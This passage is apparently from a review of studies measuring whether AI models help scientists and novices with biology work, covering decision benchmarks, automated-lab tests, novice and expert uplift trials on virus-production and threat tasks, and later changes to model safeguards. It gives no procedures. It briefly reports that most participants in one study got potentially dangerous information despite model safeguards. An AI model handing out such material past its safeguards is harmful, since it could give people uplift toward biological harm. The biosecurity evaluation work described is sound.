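Specialists have to decide what to do next as well as interpret results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could make such decisions, using 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an agent received the records that existed when the scientists had to make a decision, then had to make that decision itself. Reilly and colleagues marked its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

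GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. With only 20 tasks, the margin of error was about 7 or 8 points either way. The five agents tested met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

These scores probably understate how well the agents would do in ordinary work, because Reilly and colleagues revised tasks that were too easy. Another competent laboratory might also have made a different decision from the one they treated as correct. The three researchers work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for other organisations and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need them.

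Reilly and colleagues also tested whether the agents lacked the necessary knowledge. For five decisions that every agent had got wrong, they added one sentence to the task pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, and it then got all five right. In one task, a drug had caused an early change in cells that later died, but nobody had tested whether the change caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. After the researchers added the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," GPT-6 Astra's score for the task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

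GPT-6 Astra had only one attempt at each task with the hint, but luck is an unlikely explanation for all five successes. If the model had a 20% chance of making each decision correctly without help, the chance of getting all five right would be

0.2⁵ = 0.0003

The result resembles what happened when Gick and Holyoak told students that an earlier story might help with the tumour problem. The principle in the hint is useful in every science, so the failure was not due to missing biological knowledge. However, Reilly and colleagues knew the right answers when they wrote the hints. A scientist has to work out which of many sound principles matters most in a particular case, and they had already done this for the model. In practice, an expert might give such a hint, but a novice probably could not.

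OpenAI researchers found a similar weakness when they tested models on *GeneBench-Pro*, a benchmark of long analyses of biological data. The models often completed much of an analysis and detected signs of problems in the data but did not change their method in response. GPT-5.5 scored 12.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0%.

### Models that control laboratory equipment

A model can also test its decisions by running real experiments on automated equipment. DeepTech describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which researchers from several universities connected seven models to two automated laboratories. The models proposed experiments, machines carried them out, and the models used the measurements to decide what to try next. The 4,079 experiments involved harmless chemistry, such as mixing liquids to match a colour.

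GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 for finding good recipes in a simulated laboratory but only 16.5 in real ones. In most of these tasks, a model had 12 rounds of experiments to reach the target. When there were eight ingredients to mix, no model met the strict standard in any of 54 runs. Some of the difficulty was physical, since the models' combined success rate at dispensing an exact amount of resin fell from 86.9% with the thinnest resin to 32.9% with the thickest.

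The researchers also made some equipment start dispensing the wrong amounts partway through a run, without telling the model. Models recovered in 12 of these 20 runs. Google's Gemini had been the best at finding recipes, but it did not recover in any of its three runs. Anthropic's Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly inferred that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Models in GeneBench-Pro also identified problems without fully acting on them.

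Models have been more successful when they could run many more experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins over six rounds. According to DeepTech, this cut production costs by about 40% compared with the previous best method. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard DNA-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient.

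These successes show that a model can improve a procedure when a well-equipped laboratory keeps measuring the results. They are weaker evidence that a model could replace a specialist where experiments are slow and limited in number, because each poor choice wastes much more of the available time.

For its GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI had a model carry out a task equivalent to several weeks of work in a simulated laboratory. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to design experiments with harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret data without further guidance. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning. GPT-5.5's drop from 90.7 to 16.5 is a reason to be cautious about success in a simulation, although the two tests involved very different work.

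### Novices in a real laboratory

People can do the physical laboratory work that a model cannot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this arrangement, a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. Earlier wet-lab studies had at most ten participants or were short. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

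The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use websites and videos but no AI. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions or help from other people. They attempted five tasks that together represented producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) did so. In the terms of Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio,

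U = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

Too few people succeeded in either group to show whether AI made people better or worse. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large harm and a large benefit. Even if the true success rate with AI were double the internet group's, a trial of this size would detect the improvement less than half the time.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. At 21 of the 22 intermediate stages recorded across four tasks, more of the AI group than of the internet group reached the stage.

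After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. A small benefit is therefore likely, but a fivefold improvement on such tasks would be hard to reconcile with the data.

The result applies to people like those in the trial, using models from mid-2025. A determined person might work longer than eight weeks, but might also lack a fully equipped laboratory. The models had no safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the small effect. People also did use the models often, sending an average of 23 messages a day, and 60% of them uploaded images. Both groups still rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped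 them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

Written tests had suggested that the models could do much more. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, points out that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. METR also says that in-depth studies often take too long to fit between commercial releases. By the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

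### Bad hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the small effect is that the models gave good advice but novices lacked the skill to follow it. This would support the view that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. SecureBio and RAND researchers tested this explanation by examining participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on one task, assembling DNA. Participants first had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then carry out the work by hand.

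Of the 77 people with AI, 60 began the task by requesting materials and 12 eventually succeeded. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt and another 4 used the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had made nearly all the failures seem to happen during the manual work, because it counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials even though many had also requested wrong ones.

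| What happened to the 60 people who began | Original count | After reading the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Their choice of materials or method could not have worked | 4 | 31 |
| Their choice could have worked, but they failed | 44 | 17 |
| They succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The reanalysis therefore attributes much of the failure to people's planning rather than their manual skill. The models were at least partly responsible, because they frequently gave incorrect advice on this task. They also responded poorly to badly written questions. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and are less sensitive to how people phrase questions.

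Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues describe this as the highest the success rate for the manual stage could be, and there are several reasons not to treat it as a clean estimate:

- The people who found a workable plan may have been more careful or more able than the others, and so better at the manual work too.
- The researchers classified people by their last attempt. Someone who began with a workable plan, failed at the manual work and switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure.
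- People could try as often as they liked within the eight weeks, so 41% is not the chance of success on a single attempt.
- With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%, even without the other problems.

If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If the 31 people with unworkable plans were only half as good at the manual work as the other 29, there would have been about 18. Even with 25 successes, only about a third of the 77 people who had AI would have succeeded.

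This calculation covers one task, which Rodriguez and colleagues chose partly because they expected models to be especially useful for its computer-based stage. In other tasks, manual skill could account for more of the failures. A better model might also help people correct their handling, which would raise the 41%. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to measure the combined effect.

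### Novices on computer tasks

The same generation of models helped novices far more when the work took place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions from eight sets of difficult problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some of the problems took up to 13 hours. With AI, people were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

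Novices with AI also beat expert biologists who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. This comparison favours the novices, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. A model can do the whole task when the question is a written one, and a person who distrusts a correct answer or asks for the wrong thing only makes the result worse. Much of the fourfold gain may therefore reflect how well the model answers questions rather than an improvement in what the person can do. A novice cannot copy a model's skill so directly in a laboratory.

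A study by the UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar gain in planning. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so they can make a benefit look larger than a simple ratio does. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 20 to 80, or 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be 4.7 × 0.25 = 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of

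1.175 ÷ (1 + 1.175) = 54%

In this example, 2.7 times as many people would succeed, and they would have succeeded only at writing a plan.

The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks when they had a model, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures, and persistence may explain the correlation, since people who keep trying may both ask more questions and succeed more often. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they grew cells successfully.

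Members of the public may now get less help than people in these studies did. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards, but developers have since strengthened these protections. Claude Fable 5.1, the general version of Anthropic's September 2026 model, has safeguards that prevent it from performing certain biology tasks. According to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic sends flagged life sciences requests to another model, Claude Opus 5, and invites selected US organisations to apply for the less restricted version of the September model.

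### Trials with trained biologists

A trained biologist might use AI better than a novice, because the biologist can spot bad advice and already has basic manual skill. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, on written tasks about biological threats. With AI, the biologists' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the trial did not establish that experts benefit more.

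In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported a controlled human uplift trial. In Anthropic's trial, contractors in groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to write plans with or without a model.

Anthropic later tested biologists with doctorates on a written virology task. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the average number of critical failures in answers from participants using different models.

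| Model that the biologists used | Average critical failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

Nobody produced a complete procedure. People who used Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those who used the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because small groups of experts differ by chance. The improvement with Mythos Preview could also be partly due to chance.

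The absence of a flawless answer is also weaker evidence than it seems. If failures were independent and followed the Poisson distribution that Luria and Delbrück used for rare events, the chance of an answer with no critical failures would be

e⁻⁴·³ = 0.014

Only about one answer in 74 would be flawless, so a small trial would probably not include one. In practice, flawless answers would be more common than this because some people are better than others. Even a flawless written answer would leave all the manual work to do.

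OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether an unrestricted version of GPT-6.2 could suggest new biological threats. The experts asked brief, open-ended questions, as someone without specialist knowledge might. Turner quotes their verdict that the model struggled to combine known ideas into new ones. This is two people's judgement of one way of using the model, and it does not show what specialists could achieve by guiding it closely.

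No one appears to have published a randomised trial comparing trained biologists' wet-lab work with and without AI. Such a trial is harder to design than one with novices because experts vary so much in laboratory skill. A postdoctoral researcher who grows cells every day and a professor who has not done so for ten years might both count as experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the skilled people in one group. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each biologist do some tasks with AI and others without it, much as Harrison and Schunn tested the same students inside and outside their own field.

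The most informative participants in a trial might be biologists working outside their own speciality, like Schunn and Anderson's task experts. Many would have the basic manual skill that Active Site's novices lacked. If a model could supply the specialist knowledge they were missing, it might help them more than it helps novices or specialists. Ouagrham-Gormley found that biologists in the historical weapons programmes struggled to move between specialities. A trial with harmless materials could test whether AI makes such a move easier.
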